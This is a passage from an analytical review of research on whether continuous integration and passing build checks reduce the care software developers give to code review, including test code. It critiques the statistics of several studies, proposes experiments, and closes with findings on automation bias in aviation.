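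Unlike a plain comparison of averages, the Travis study's regression discontinuity design would filter out a steady drift of this kind. But it wouldn't filter out the effect of a new rule that a project introduced along with CI, and some of the developers Zhao and colleagues surveyed had changed their way of working at about that time. A comparison group would help. Guo and Leitner (2019) used one in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* and saw no speed-up in the delivery of merged changes in projects that had never introduced CI, so projects don't improve on every measure just by getting older. A similar group for comments would show how much discussion declines in projects that never adopt CI.

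### Talk can move elsewhere, and reviewers can run short of time

Developers also talk in places these studies don't cover. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), a Never Work in Theory commentary on an earlier version of the bot study, points out that the researchers couldn't see email or private messages. A project that sets up CI may well set up a chat channel in the same month. If two developers then settle a design question in chat and write only "looks good" on the pull request, the repository shows almost no discussion.

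Reviewers may also have more to review. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the number of people available to review code limits how far a project can grow, however much testing it automates. Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, found that teams using CI could integrate more outside contributions. If a maintainer who used to review ten requests a week now reviews fifteen in the same hours, each request gets a third less time. Adopting CI would then have contributed to a real loss of scrutiny, even if the maintainer trusted a passing check no more than before. Adding another reviewer might fix this, but hiding the check results would not.

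### Did more bugs reach users?

Vasilescu and Yu's study found that teams took in more outside contributions after adopting CI, without an observable loss of quality. Users' bug reports, one of the measures, didn't increase, although one might expect them to if reviewers had become careless. According to Guo and Leitner's summary, the study also found that core developers discovered more bugs after adopting CI. This is the best evidence that tests and review together didn't get worse overall.

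It is weaker evidence about review alone. In the invented project of the previous section, adding tests slightly reduced the number of escaped defects even when the reviewer became half as careful. A count of all reported bugs would fall slightly after adoption, but it would not show that users were meeting fewer coding slips and many more misread requirements.

The number of bug reports also rises and falls with the number of users, even if the code stays the same. Some faults that careful reviewers prevent, such as duplicated logic or confusing structure, may never lead to a report.

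### What would separate efficient review from neglect?

Efficient review and neglect both reduce the number of comments, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more comment counts. They should differ in what reviewers still comment on, how long reviewers spend reading, and which defects reviewers miss.

| Measure | If machines took over routine work | If reviewers became less careful |
|---|---|---|
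| Comments on formatting or failing tests | Fall | Fall |
| Comments on requirements and design | Hold steady or rise | Fall |
| Updates that answer a reviewer's non-routine comment | Hold steady or rise | Fall |
| Time spent reading code that the checks don't cover | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Escaped defects that the tests couldn't have caught | Hold steady or fall | Rise |

Public repositories already contain some of this information. Researchers could sort comments by subject for the same projects before and after adoption, as Sun and colleagues did for comments on test code. They could also use the times of failed checks, comments and updates to estimate what prompted each update. If an author pushes a fix ten minutes after a test fails and before anyone has commented, the failure probably prompted it. Cassee and colleagues' public code includes a script that identifies "effective"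 review comments, as Bosu and colleagues define them. Researchers could build on it to check whether the comments that disappeared had mattered.

Reading time and escaped defects are harder to measure. Few projects keep activity logs like Google's. To sort escaped defects, someone has to trace each bug to the change that introduced it and judge whether the tests could reasonably have caught it. People will disagree about some cases, and they should judge them without knowing whether the change came before or after adoption. Researchers would also need to account for the size and difficulty of the changes, since reviewers can spend less time on smaller changes without being less careful.

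A company with many teams could go further and introduce CI to them in random order over a year. Teams still waiting would show how discussion changes without CI, and the random order would keep the teams most eager to reorganise from all going first. If the company kept its review rules and chat tools the same throughout and measured the work as in the table, fewer comments on requirements combined with more misreadings that escape review would be hard to attribute to more efficient reviewing.

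## Does a green or red result change how an individual pull request is reviewed?

To find out whether reviewers treat passing and failing changes differently, researchers have to compare pull requests within projects that already use CI, because the adoption studies can't show this. In those projects, a reviewer may wait for a green mark before starting to read, count it in favour of merging, or read less closely because of it.

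Only the last of these is a loss of scrutiny, and the other two can hide it. Suppose reviewers on a project never look at a change until it passes its checks, and then leave three comments on average. If they hadn't seen the passing result, they would have read more carefully and left four. A researcher would find an average of three comments after passing builds and none after failing ones, and might conclude that a pass makes people review more.

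### Do passing builds attract more comments?

Rahman and Roy reached that conclusion in the study most often cited on this point. They used data from *TravisTorrent* (Beller, Gousios and Zaidman, 2017), which links Travis build logs to GitHub records for 1,359 projects. They selected about 578,000 builds triggered by pull requests and counted a build as reviewed if it had at least one review comment. They suggested that reviewers feel more comfortable putting effort into code that has already met a quality threshold.

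Their own counts give almost the same rate for passed and failed builds. In the table, an errored build is one that broke before the tests could run, for instance because a dependency didn't install.

| Build result | Builds | Builds with review comments | Share with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41.3% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 27,262 | 34.5% |
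| Cancelled | 3,984 | 1,368 | 34.3% |

Failed builds were reviewed more often than passed ones by 0.3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance even in a sample this large. Rahman and Roy did find a statistical link between build results and review, but their test covered all four results together, and the lower review rates for errored and cancelled builds would be enough to produce one. Passed builds make up 71% of the reviewed builds mainly because 69% of all builds passed.

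Their correlation analysis has a similar weakness. For each project and each pull request, they related the number of builds with a given result to the number of built commits that received reviews. Busy projects have more passed builds, failed builds and reviewed commits than quiet ones. Because most builds pass, the number of passed builds will tend to follow the number of reviewed commits most closely.

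A bigger problem is that the dataset counts comments made before the build result they are supposed to depend on. According to Rahman and Roy, it generally counts the comments made between the previous build and the current one. Suppose a build fails at 10:00, a reviewer points out a missing case at 10:30, and the author's corrected version passes at 11:00. The dataset attaches the 10:30 comment to the 11:00 build, so a comment that followed a failure counts as review of a passing build. Beller and colleagues describe the field as the number of comments on the pull request, but they also say that all their measures reflect the moment of the commit, which also places the comments before the result.

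Rahman and Roy partly dealt with this by looking at the result of the previous build. In 8,870 of 31,648 pull requests, the number of comments changed from one build to the next. The previous build had passed in 64% of these cases and failed in 26%. They took this to confirm that passed builds trigger the most review. But 69% of all builds passed and only 16% failed, so failed builds preceded a change in comments more often than their share of all builds would suggest.

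That doesn't establish the opposite conclusion either. The percentages compare pull requests with builds, and the paper doesn't report how many previous builds passed or failed. A failed build usually leads to another build, because the author has to fix something, whereas a passing build is often the last one before the merge. The analysis counts comments only with a later build, so it leaves out many of the reviews that followed a passing build. It also counts decreases in the number of comments as changes, and more than a quarter of the pull requests had at least one decrease.

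The paper's model predicted whether comments would change after a build and was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its inputs included file changes and earlier comments as well as the build result, so the accuracy doesn't show how much the build result contributed. The study is therefore weak evidence that a passing build either increases or reduces discussion.

### Waiting for green before reading

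There is better evidence that some reviewers require checks to pass before they start a review. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues surveyed 450 participants in 73 open-source projects for *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*. In 51 of the remarks about code review, developers said CI spares them from reviewing changes that break the build. One developer said of their team, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green."

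Reviewers do not always wait for CI to finish before they start. Silva and colleagues studied 942 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in ten closed-source projects, then held a focus group of about an hour with four reviewers. One reviewer said that people sometimes have to wait for the build and its reports before they start. Another said that a slow pipeline makes them unsure about reviewing early, since the code might not pass. The first reviewer also described reviews that go ahead once the developer marks the work as complete, regardless of the pipeline's status. When asked whether total review time rises in proportion to CI time, two of the four moderately disagreed, one was neutral and one moderately agreed.

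The merge request data are consistent with reviewers having a mixture of habits. Requests with longer CI runs tended to have longer reviews in most of the projects, with correlations as high as 0.93 (1 means the two rankings match perfectly). Silva and colleagues measured review time from the opening of a request to its merge, so it includes any time reviewers spent waiting for the tests. Requests with more failed builds took longer in three projects, and requests with more successful jobs (the individual steps within a build) also took longer in three projects. A request that stays open longer collects more runs of every kind, so these correlations can't show that a failure slows reviewers down.

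*Pull Request Latency Explained* (2021) provides indirect evidence that people wait for CI results before deciding on a pull request. When the same person submitted and closed a pull request, the median time to a decision was 51 minutes without CI and 310 minutes with it. When two different people were involved, the medians were about 15 hours without CI and 24 hours with it. People who could merge their own work immediately may have waited for the tests to finish, though projects with CI differ from projects without it in many other ways. These figures also don't separate pull requests that passed CI from those that failed.

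Unreliable build results can delay merging. Durieux and colleagues found that pull requests took a median of 48 hours to merge if someone had restarted a build and 16 hours otherwise, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary, *Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2021). But more complex projects restart builds more often, and their changes may take longer to review anyway. In over half of the cases, developers examined and restarted the build within an hour of its first run, so they were evidently watching for the result.

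If a team reviews only pull requests that have passed their checks, its reviewers spend no time on code that the author is about to rewrite. Authors may miss some early advice on design, but waiting for the checks does not in itself give reviewers a reason to read less carefully once they start.

### Green as a reason to merge

Several studies have found that passing changes are more likely to be merged. In *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration*, Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019) analysed 64,865 pull request discussions in 69 open-source projects, read 857 of them closely and surveyed 13 developers. Pull requests with a passing build had a higher chance of being merged, by a factor of about 1.5 according to Bernardo and colleagues' summary. If that factor is a ratio of odds, a project that merges 60% of its failing requests would merge about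 69% of its passing ones. If it is a ratio of probabilities, the project would merge 90% of them. Bernardo and colleagues elsewhere call the advantage slight, which fits a ratio of odds better.

Zampetti and colleagues found that other features of the process mattered more to the decision to merge than the build result. Developers also described good reasons to merge a failing change. The failure might come from a minor style warning, or someone might have opened a separate pull request to deal with it. Developers can also end up discussing the failure itself. In many of the pull requests, they had to solve awkward problems with the CI configuration. Comments about a broken build server add to the comment count for failing changes even if nobody has looked at the code more closely.

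Larger datasets also link failures to rejection. Yu and colleagues, again as summarised by Bernardo and colleagues, found that breaking the build raised the likelihood of rejection by 89.6%. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) modelled the outcomes of 3,347,937 pull requests in 11,230 projects. Among pull requests that used CI, the share of builds that failed accounted for 18% of the variation the model explained, compared with 26% for how long the request stayed open and 21% for whether the submitter also closed it.

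Findings on speed are less consistent. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* describes a 2016 study of 653,404 pull requests, which concluded that build results can lead teams to merge sooner. The study compared requests with and without build information, so it can't separate the effect of a pass from the effect of using CI at all. Some developers in Bernardo and colleagues' survey said that CI makes review faster, but in the same researchers' project data, 73% of the projects merged pull requests faster before adopting Travis than after.

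How much weight people give to passing checks may also depend on their role. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 9,427 pull requests written with coding agents. Core developers, defined as those who do the largest share of a project's authoring and reviewing, more consistently required passing checks before accepting a change. Less involved developers were more likely to merge without running any checks.

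Many projects forbid merging a red change, so a higher merge rate for green changes is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. One developer surveyed by Bernardo and colleagues gave the rule as "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge." Deciding that a change looks sane could take ten seconds or an hour of careful reading. In Zhang and colleagues' data, submitters closed 43.6% of the requests themselves, so many of these may have had no other reviewer. Rejections can be equally weak evidence of scrutiny. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found neither comments nor CI failures on 33.1% of the rejected agent-written requests it examined.

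### Green as a reason to look less

The direct evidence that people read passing changes less closely comes from a few developers' comments. In Bernardo and colleagues' survey, 43 remarks were about greater confidence. One developer said that review takes less time with CI "because you are more confident the PR works", and that reviewers then focus more on code quality than on checking the logic.

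Shifting attention this way makes sense if the project's tests cover its logic well, but the remark isn't enough to tell whether they do. If the tests have gaps, as the online shop's did, a reviewer who skips the logic will probably miss the same mistakes as the tests.

Another developer in the survey rejected the idea altogether, arguing that reviewers get only "one bit of information from CI" and are expected to look carefully at the code, not at the CI results. That describes what reviewers should do. People's accounts of their own attention are poor evidence of what they actually do, whether they report an effect or deny one.

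Silva and colleagues' data contain one possible sign of lighter review. In one project, requests with more successful builds also had more commits that authors merged themselves, and in one project requests with more failed builds had fewer. Both correlations were fairly strong, at 0.67 and −0.68. A team might let authors skip a colleague's review when the build is green. It might equally let its most trusted developers merge their own work, and those developers may break the build less often. The correlations could also be due to chance, since they were picked from a matrix of 32 measures in each of ten projects.

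The repository studies support the view that reviewers treat a passing result as a reason to merge, which fits what developers say about waiting for one. The studies don't show that a pass makes reviewers read less closely, but they could easily have missed such an effect, since none measured reading time or which defects reviewers overlooked.

### Passing changes are different to begin with

Even with perfect records of reading time, a comparison of green and red changes would be misleading, because the tests don't hand out their results at random. Suppose a project receives 100 simple changes and 100 complex ones. Reviewers leave one comment on each simple change and five on each complex change, and never look at the test results. If 90 of the simple changes pass and 50 of the complex ones do, the averages come out like this:

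- Passing changes get (90 × 1 + 50 × 5) / 140, or 2.4 comments each.
- Failing changes get (10 × 1 + 50 × 5) / 60, or 4.3 comments each.

Passing changes seem to get 1.9 fewer comments, although the check results had no effect on anyone. This selection problem can also work in the other direction. If failures come mostly from careless newcomers whom reviewers tend to ignore, passing changes will seem to attract extra attention.

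Researchers can compare changes of similar size by authors of similar experience. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has 95 features that might help, from the length of the description to the author's previous success rate, but it doesn't include how well the author understood the task or whether the reviewer expected trouble. Adjusting for the number of commits, as the bot and Actions studies did, would also hide part of the effect of a failed test, because the failure leads the author to push another commit, which may prompt the reviewer to look again.

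Comparing reviews of the same pull request before and after its checks pass holds the author and the task constant. But the passing version usually comes second, when the reviewer may already have read most of the code and made the obvious comments, so fewer new comments would be normal even if the reviewer had never seen the check results.

### Failures that happen by chance

Unreliable tests offer a way to get around this problem, because they sometimes turn a change red for reasons unrelated to its code. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied 66,932 reviews in OpenStack, where developers who suspect a false failure can comment "recheck" to run the tests again on the same code. Developers did this for 36,783 of the 142,165 versions that had failed, and 42% of those rechecked eventually passed. For these roughly 15,000 versions, about one in nine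 of all that failed, the red result was probably a poor guide to the quality of the author's work.

Researchers could compare reviews of these versions while they were red with reviews of similar versions that passed the first time. They would need to rerun a random sample of failures themselves, because developers choose which ones to recheck and may choose the changes they trust most. They would also need to compare changes that went through the same tests. Maipradit and colleagues found that results changed most often in integration tests, which check how parts of a system work together, and a change that triggers many of those tests may be harder to review.

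Comparing red and green versions of a pull request would still have two problems. Experienced reviewers learn which tests are unreliable and may ignore their failures, which would make the effect look smaller than it is for failures they believe are real. And if reviewers were waiting for the checks to pass, the red versions would have few comments because nobody had started reading them.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

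Changes with a chance failure also suit an experiment, because each has a real failing result and a real passing result for identical code, and researchers could show reviewers either one. They would choose changes with a known defect that the tests had missed, some caused by a coding slip and some by a misread requirement, and recruit developers who know the language but have never seen the changes.

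An experiment could test this by having each developer review nine changes, three with a green mark, three with a red mark and three with no result. The researchers would assign the marks at random, so that different people saw the same change with a green mark, a red mark or no result. Everyone would start reading straight away and nobody would decide whether to merge, so neither waiting for checks to pass nor the merge decision could explain differences between the reviews. The researchers would record how long people spent on each part of the code, what they commented on and whether they found the defect. They should also include some changes without defects, to check that reviewers who find more defects aren't just objecting to everything.

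The most important comparison is between reviews with a green result and reviews with no result. If reviewers find more defects under red than under green, red may have made them more suspicious, or green may have made them less careful. Distinguishing the two requires reviews with no result as a baseline. Comparing how many slips and how many misread requirements reviewers find would also show whether they shifted their attention between kinds of defect or became less careful overall.

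Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find the defect 60% of the time without a result and 50% of the time with a green mark. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 reviews of defective changes under each condition, or 130 developers if all nine changes contain a defect. They would need more reviews to study slips and misreadings separately.

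People may also review more carefully when they know researchers are watching. A company could test the effect of showing results in ordinary work by having its review tool hide them on a random half of pull requests until reviewers submit their first review. The tool would have to assign each request to a half when the author opens it, before any test has finished, and reviewers would have to read that first version whatever the result. Passing changes in the two halves should then be alike on average, apart from what reviewers could see. The company could still block every merge until the required checks had passed, so hiding the results wouldn't let failing code through.

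## Which part of a change loses attention when tests run automatically?

Reviewers can stop looking at one part of a change even when the total number of comments stays the same. Test code matters most here, because a passing check is only as reliable as its tests. If reviewers skip the test files because the tests have passed, later passes will be less reliable.

### A faulty test can still pass

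Suppose a developer at the online shop writes a test that calculates the delivery fee on a 60-euro order but forgets the assertion, the line that checks that the fee is zero. The test will then pass whatever fee the program charges, as long as nothing crashes. A coverage report will also count the fee function as tested, because the test runs it.

In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah (2015) found 5,556 reports of fixed test bugs in Apache Software Foundation projects and classified a random sample of 443. In 97% of these, the test had failed although the production code was correct. In the other 15, which the researchers call "silent horrors", the test passed although the production code was or could have been wrong. Six of the 15 tests lacked an assertion, four had a faulty one, and five didn't exercise the code as intended. One test in Jackrabbit,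 a content store, ran its queries in a session where the test data wasn't visible, so it always checked an empty result. Two of the 15 tests failed once developers repaired them, exposing bugs in the production code.

Silent faults are probably more common than these figures suggest. People report tests that wrongly fail because the failures hold up their work, but a test that wrongly passes can go unnoticed until someone reads it.

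An unreviewed test can also make later passes less reliable, because it stays in the suite and runs again on new changes. In the invented project of 1,000 changes, the tests caught 90 of 100 coding slips. Suppose 20 of those catches happened only because reviewers had earlier asked for a missing case or a stricter assertion. Without that review, 30 slips would pass instead of 10, and the share of passing changes with a slip would rise from 1.1% to 3.2%. The pass rate would also rise, from 90.5% to 92.5%, so a team that watched only that rate would think its code was improving.

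### Reviewers discussed tests less even before GitHub Actions

In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 300,000 Gerrit reviews from the open-source projects Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, and interviewed 12 developers. When a change contained both production and test files, reviewers commented on 43% of the production files and 29% of the test files.

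This would be sensible if tests rarely contained defects, but Vahabzadeh and colleagues found fixed test bugs in 47% of the Apache projects, so reviewers can't assume that tests are sound. Spadini and colleagues ranked nine characteristics of a file by how well each one predicts defects, and whether the file was a test came last. They concluded that test files are no less prone to defects than production files. The ranking supports this less than it seems to, because a characteristic can come last and still be related to defects. File type scored 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample where half the files are tests and half are defective, file type would score about that if around two thirds of one type and one third of the other were defective. The score doesn't show which type is worse.

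Reviewers readily discussed tests when a change contained nothing else, commenting on 48% of the files, compared with 44% in changes that contained only production code. Some of their comments were the kind that would expose a silent fault, such as "Where is the assert for the non synchronized case?" Reviewers seem to give tests less attention mainly when they have to divide their time between tests and production code.

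The interviews suggest why. Five of the 12 developers said they sometimes don't look at the test files because it is enough that the files are there. Another said their manager calls about bugs in production but not about bugs in tests. Tests can also take longer to review than the code they check. One developer said a function that adds two numbers might need about fifteen test cases. Most test code is new, so the reviewer can't focus on a small difference from an earlier version. Modifying or deleting an existing test requires an understanding of what it checks and why it should change, as Milanese (2026) points out in *Testing with Coding Agents*.

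The order of files on the screen may account for part of the gap. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so in a typical Java project the production code, in a folder called "main", appears before the tests, in a folder called "test". *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier received more comments. In the paper's experiment, the odds that a participant found one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, though position made no difference for another type.

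None of these explanations depends on automated checks. They could account for a steady gap between test and production code, but not, by themselves, for a gap that widens on the day a project adopts a new CI service.

### Six projects before and after GitHub Actions

Sun and colleagues repeated the Gerrit study on six GitHub projects (pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow), each written mainly in a different language. They started with 213,511 pull requests and kept 68,892 that had at least one reviewer comment and changed production or test code. Most files in the discarded requests had no comments, so the percentages below are higher than they would be for all pull requests.

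Their main measure is an odds ratio. The odds of a comment are the number of files that received one divided by the number that didn't. These are the figures for pull requests that changed both kinds of file:

| File type | Files | With comments | Without comments | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 185,660 | 66,657 (35.9%) | 119,003 | 0.5601 |
| Test | 104,898 | 28,022 (26.7%) | 76,876 | 0.3645 |

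Dividing the production odds by the test odds gives an odds ratio of 1.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that reviewers were equally likely to comment on either kind of file. In terms of probability, production files were 34% more likely to receive a comment (35.9% versus 26.7%), not 54%. Spadini and colleagues' figures give an odds ratio of 1.90. They describe tests as almost two times less likely to be discussed, but the probability of discussion was about one and a half times as high for production files as for tests.

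Reviewers on GitHub divided their comments more evenly between production and test files than reviewers on Gerrit did. As on Gerrit, the gap was smaller when a pull request contained only one kind of file. Reviewers commented on 39.3% of files in production-only requests and 38.1% in test-only ones.

Results varied widely around the average. In TensorFlow, reviewers were about equally likely to comment on tests and production code, while in VSCode the odds of a comment were about 2.9 times as high for production code as for tests. Of the 24,796 comments in VSCode's history, only 236 were on test files.

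### The shift towards production code depends on leaving out VSCode

Sun and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, like those in the adoption studies, to see whether the balance changed at adoption. They calculated the natural log of the odds ratio for each month in the year before and the year after, leaving out 15 days on either side of the adoption date. A positive jump means that reviewers moved towards production code.

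With all six projects, the estimated jump at adoption was 0.283 and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.537). Without VSCode, it was 0.329 and significant (p = 0.007), which corresponds to an odds ratio about 39% higher than before. The trend after adoption didn't change noticeably in the other five projects.

Leaving out VSCode made the estimate much more precise but hardly changed its size. Judging by the p-values, the six-project estimate is compatible with anything from a halving of the odds ratio to a tripling, while the five-project estimate is compatible with a rise of roughly 10% to 75%. The six-project result is therefore poor evidence that adoption had no effect. VSCode's reviewers commented on so few tests that one or two extra comments could greatly change a month's ratio, which could easily obscure a moderate shift in the other projects.

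Sun and colleagues justify excluding VSCode mainly by pointing out that its reviewers favoured production code far more than reviewers on the other projects did. Its erratic ratios are a better reason, because the model already gives each project its own starting level. But the researchers decided to exclude the project after seeing how much it differed, and the remaining result rests on only five adoption dates. Refitting the model without each of the other projects in turn would show whether the result depends on any one of them.

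The odds ratio also doesn't show which kind of file gained or lost comments. Starting from the overall figures, a 39% rise could mean that tests lost attention, with the share of test files receiving comments falling from 26.7% to about 21%. It could equally mean that reviewers commented on tests as often as before but commented on more production files, raising that share from 35.9% to about 44%.

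### The decline in pandas and Spark

Sun and colleagues looked at test files separately in each project. For every pull request, they calculated the share of changed test files that received a comment and the number of comments per changed test file, then took the median for each month. Both measures dropped at the adoption date in pandas, a data analysis library, and in Spark, a system for processing large datasets (p < 0.001). In Spark they continued to fall afterwards. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the medians were at or near zero before and after adoption.

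A median near zero can hide a large decline. If reviewers comment on the tests in 40 of 100 pull requests one month and 10 of 100 the next, the median is zero both times. A median can also exaggerate a small decline. If 21 pull requests each change one test file, the median share of test files with comments is 100% when reviewers comment on 11 of the files and zero when they comment on 10. The drops in pandas and Spark may therefore overstate the change in reviewers' behaviour.

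The share of pull requests whose test changes received no comment doesn't have this problem. According to the researchers' monthly charts, that share rose after adoption in pandas, Spark and TensorFlow. This makes it more likely that reviewers in those projects did comment less on tests.

It is much less clear whether GitHub Actions caused the decline, because the study dates adoption from a project's first Actions configuration file, which need not run any tests. Spark's first file dates from 13 August 2019, but developers didn't add the project's tests to it until July 2020, according to the file history in Apache Spark's *Publish failed and succeeded test reports in GitHub Actions* (2020). In Apache Spark's *Build and run the Spark with test cases in Github Actions*, a developer said they were moving the tests from Jenkins, an older CI server, because its machines had become so unstable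 that they were blocking almost all pull requests. So for about eleven of the twelve months after the study's adoption date, Spark's tests still ran on Jenkins. It is hard to see why a configuration file that didn't yet run the tests would lead reviewers to trust them more.

The pandas project also had automated tests before its cutoff. In an older contributor guide, the pandas developers explained that Travis CI would run the test suite on each pull request. The project was also changing in other ways as it adopted Actions. In *New pandas workflow*, datapythonista describes an action that only assigns issues to volunteers, as part of a plan to handle far more small contributions. According to the post, pandas had around 12 active maintainers, compared with 4 during an earlier documentation drive. More reviewers and many more small changes could both affect how often people comment on tests,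 whichever service runs them.

In both projects, the study compares reviews under an established CI service with reviews after the project adopted Actions. The introduction of automatic testing can't explain the declines, because tests already ran automatically before Actions.

### What stayed the same

Sun and colleagues found no significant change after adoption in the topics reviewers discussed when commenting on test files (p = 0.184), although the topics might have shifted if reviewers had begun to leave part of their job to the checks. They sorted 385 comments from before adoption and 385 from after it into six categories. More than half concerned improvements to code that already worked, such as clearer names, and a fifth were questions or expressions of doubt.

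Comments about defects became less common in the sample. They made up 5.5% of the total, and two thirds of them came from before adoption, or about 28 before and 14 after. With six categories to compare, a difference this size in one could easily be chance. If the fall is real, part of it may be harmless, because the category includes warnings that a test may fail when it runs, and reviewers have little need to give these when they can see that the test has passed. But the category also includes comments about invalid assertions, which a passing result can't rule out. A larger sample, with the two kinds of comment counted separately, would show whether reviewers had given up only the comments that CI made unnecessary.

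The first comment on a pull request didn't shift towards production code either. In 6,166 requests that changed both test and production files, the first comment was on a test file 25.4% of the time before adoption and 26.0% afterwards, and the regression showed no jump (p = 0.862). If reviewers had moved away from tests by as much as the 39% estimate suggests, and their first comments had followed, the share should have fallen by about 5 percentage points. With samples of this size, the simple before-and-after comparison is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 1.5 points.

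This result counts against a broad shift away from tests, but it doesn't rule out the declines in pandas and Spark. The analysis includes VSCode, covers two years on either side of adoption instead of one, and leaves out pull requests with no comments on code. If reviewers stopped commenting on tests and production code alike, the share of first comments on tests could stay the same.

About 74% of first comments were on production files, which Sun and colleagues also take as a sign that most reviewers look at production code first. But production files received 76% of all comments in pull requests that changed both production and test files, so a first comment was no more likely than any other to concern production code. Reviewers who read the tests first may also have had nothing to say about them.

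### How far the evidence supports displaced attention

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that adopting GitHub Actions "triggered a sharp pivot toward production code". The estimate behind this is significant only when VSCode is excluded, and neither the topics of comments nor the first comments changed significantly. They also report that the review of test files reached a median of zero after adoption, but the medians in three of the six projects were already at or near zero. In their conclusion, they describe a brief surge in test review before reviewers turned to production code. Their regression doesn't show this surge, since it found an immediate move towards production code and left out the weeks around adoption.

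Good evidence supports the more cautious claim that reviewers in pandas and Spark commented less on tests after the projects adopted Actions. The researchers suggest that automation had displaced manual review in these projects, and one of Spadini and colleagues' interviews shows how this could happen. A developer said they usually downloaded a change to see its tests run. If a CI service already shows that the tests pass, that step is unnecessary, but a reviewer who skips it may also miss the chance to open the test files and notice a missing assertion. Because both projects had CI before they adopted Actions, the pandas and Spark study can't show how often this happens when a project first automates its tests. It also combines changes that passed with changes that failed, so it doesn't show whether reviewers read the tests less closely after seeing that the checks passed.

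Fewer comments on tests don't necessarily mean worse tests. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that active reviewing is not the same as effective reviewing. Researchers could check whether the tests got worse by comparing those that pandas and Spark merged in the year before adoption with those merged in the year after, injecting the same kinds of fault into the code each set covers. If the later tests caught as many faults, the loss of comments probably did the projects little harm. If they caught fewer, a passing check had become weaker evidence that the code worked while reviewers were examining the tests less.

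## Is trust in a green check a form of automation bias?

A reviewer who skips a test file because the tests have passed may be saving time sensibly or trusting the result too much. Psychologists call such excessive trust automation bias. They have studied it mostly in cockpits and hospitals, where people with a good but imperfect aid miss problems they would otherwise have noticed. Automation bias is therefore a plausible reason for careless reviews of passing changes, but its effect on code review is harder to show because the experiments discussed below varied the comments reviewers saw, not the test results.

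Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In the online shop, a reviewer makes this error by overlooking the fault at exactly 50 euros because every test passed. A commission error is following the aid's advice when it is wrong. This happens if a faulty test turns the check red when a later developer corrects the function, and a reviewer tells that developer to put the fault back. Trust in a green check leads mainly to omission errors, because a pass only means that no test failed.

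### When reliance becomes bias

A missed defect doesn't prove automation bias, because a reviewer who sensibly relies on strong tests to catch coding slips will still sometimes let one through. To establish bias, a researcher would have to show that the reviewer misses defects they would have found without the green check, and that the tests' strength and the time saved don't make up for those misses.

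Checking whether reviewers' trust in a green check varies with its reliability can help show whether that trust is automation bias. A well-calibrated reviewer relaxes when code has thorough tests and stays alert when it has hardly any. A reviewer who relaxes equally in both cases is responding only to the fact that the check is green. Both reviewers might spend ten minutes on an average change, so average review time wouldn't distinguish them.

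### Missed gauges in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives fuller details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

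Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The table sets these errors beside the events on which the aid worked. Some entries come from subtracting the reported figures from one another.

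| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused errors but still improved the total by five events. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which fits the events where the aid failed but not the totals in the NASA report. On these figures, an aid that failed only by not alerting people could have missed about a quarter of all events before it did more harm than good, if people kept treating it the same way. That calculation weights every event equally, though, and catching one engine fire matters more to a pilot than making several radio calls on time.

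The students' stated beliefs suggest that their reliance on the aid wasn't reasonable. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students thought it announced only 81%. People who believe that an aid misses about one event in five have good reason to keep looking at the perfectly accurate gauges in front of them. The students gave these estimates after the session, so they may have been less sceptical while flying.

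The aid also didn't free up attention for other work. Students who had it followed the moving target no better than the others and reported as much effort. People don't necessarily shift the attention an aid saves them to the work it doesn't cover, so reviewers may not use the time CI saves them to think about requirements and design, as some hope.

Relying on automation is more defensible for a code reviewer than it was for these students. The students could avoid every error by checking a gauge that was never wrong, while a reviewer's own reading is fallible. In the railway signalling experiment, people who checked code by reading it missed about 43% of the planted faults.

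Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots received a false engine-fire warning during a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. They could have checked five other indicators of fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Developers who say they look carefully at the code whatever the CI result may also be sincerely mistaken about what they do.

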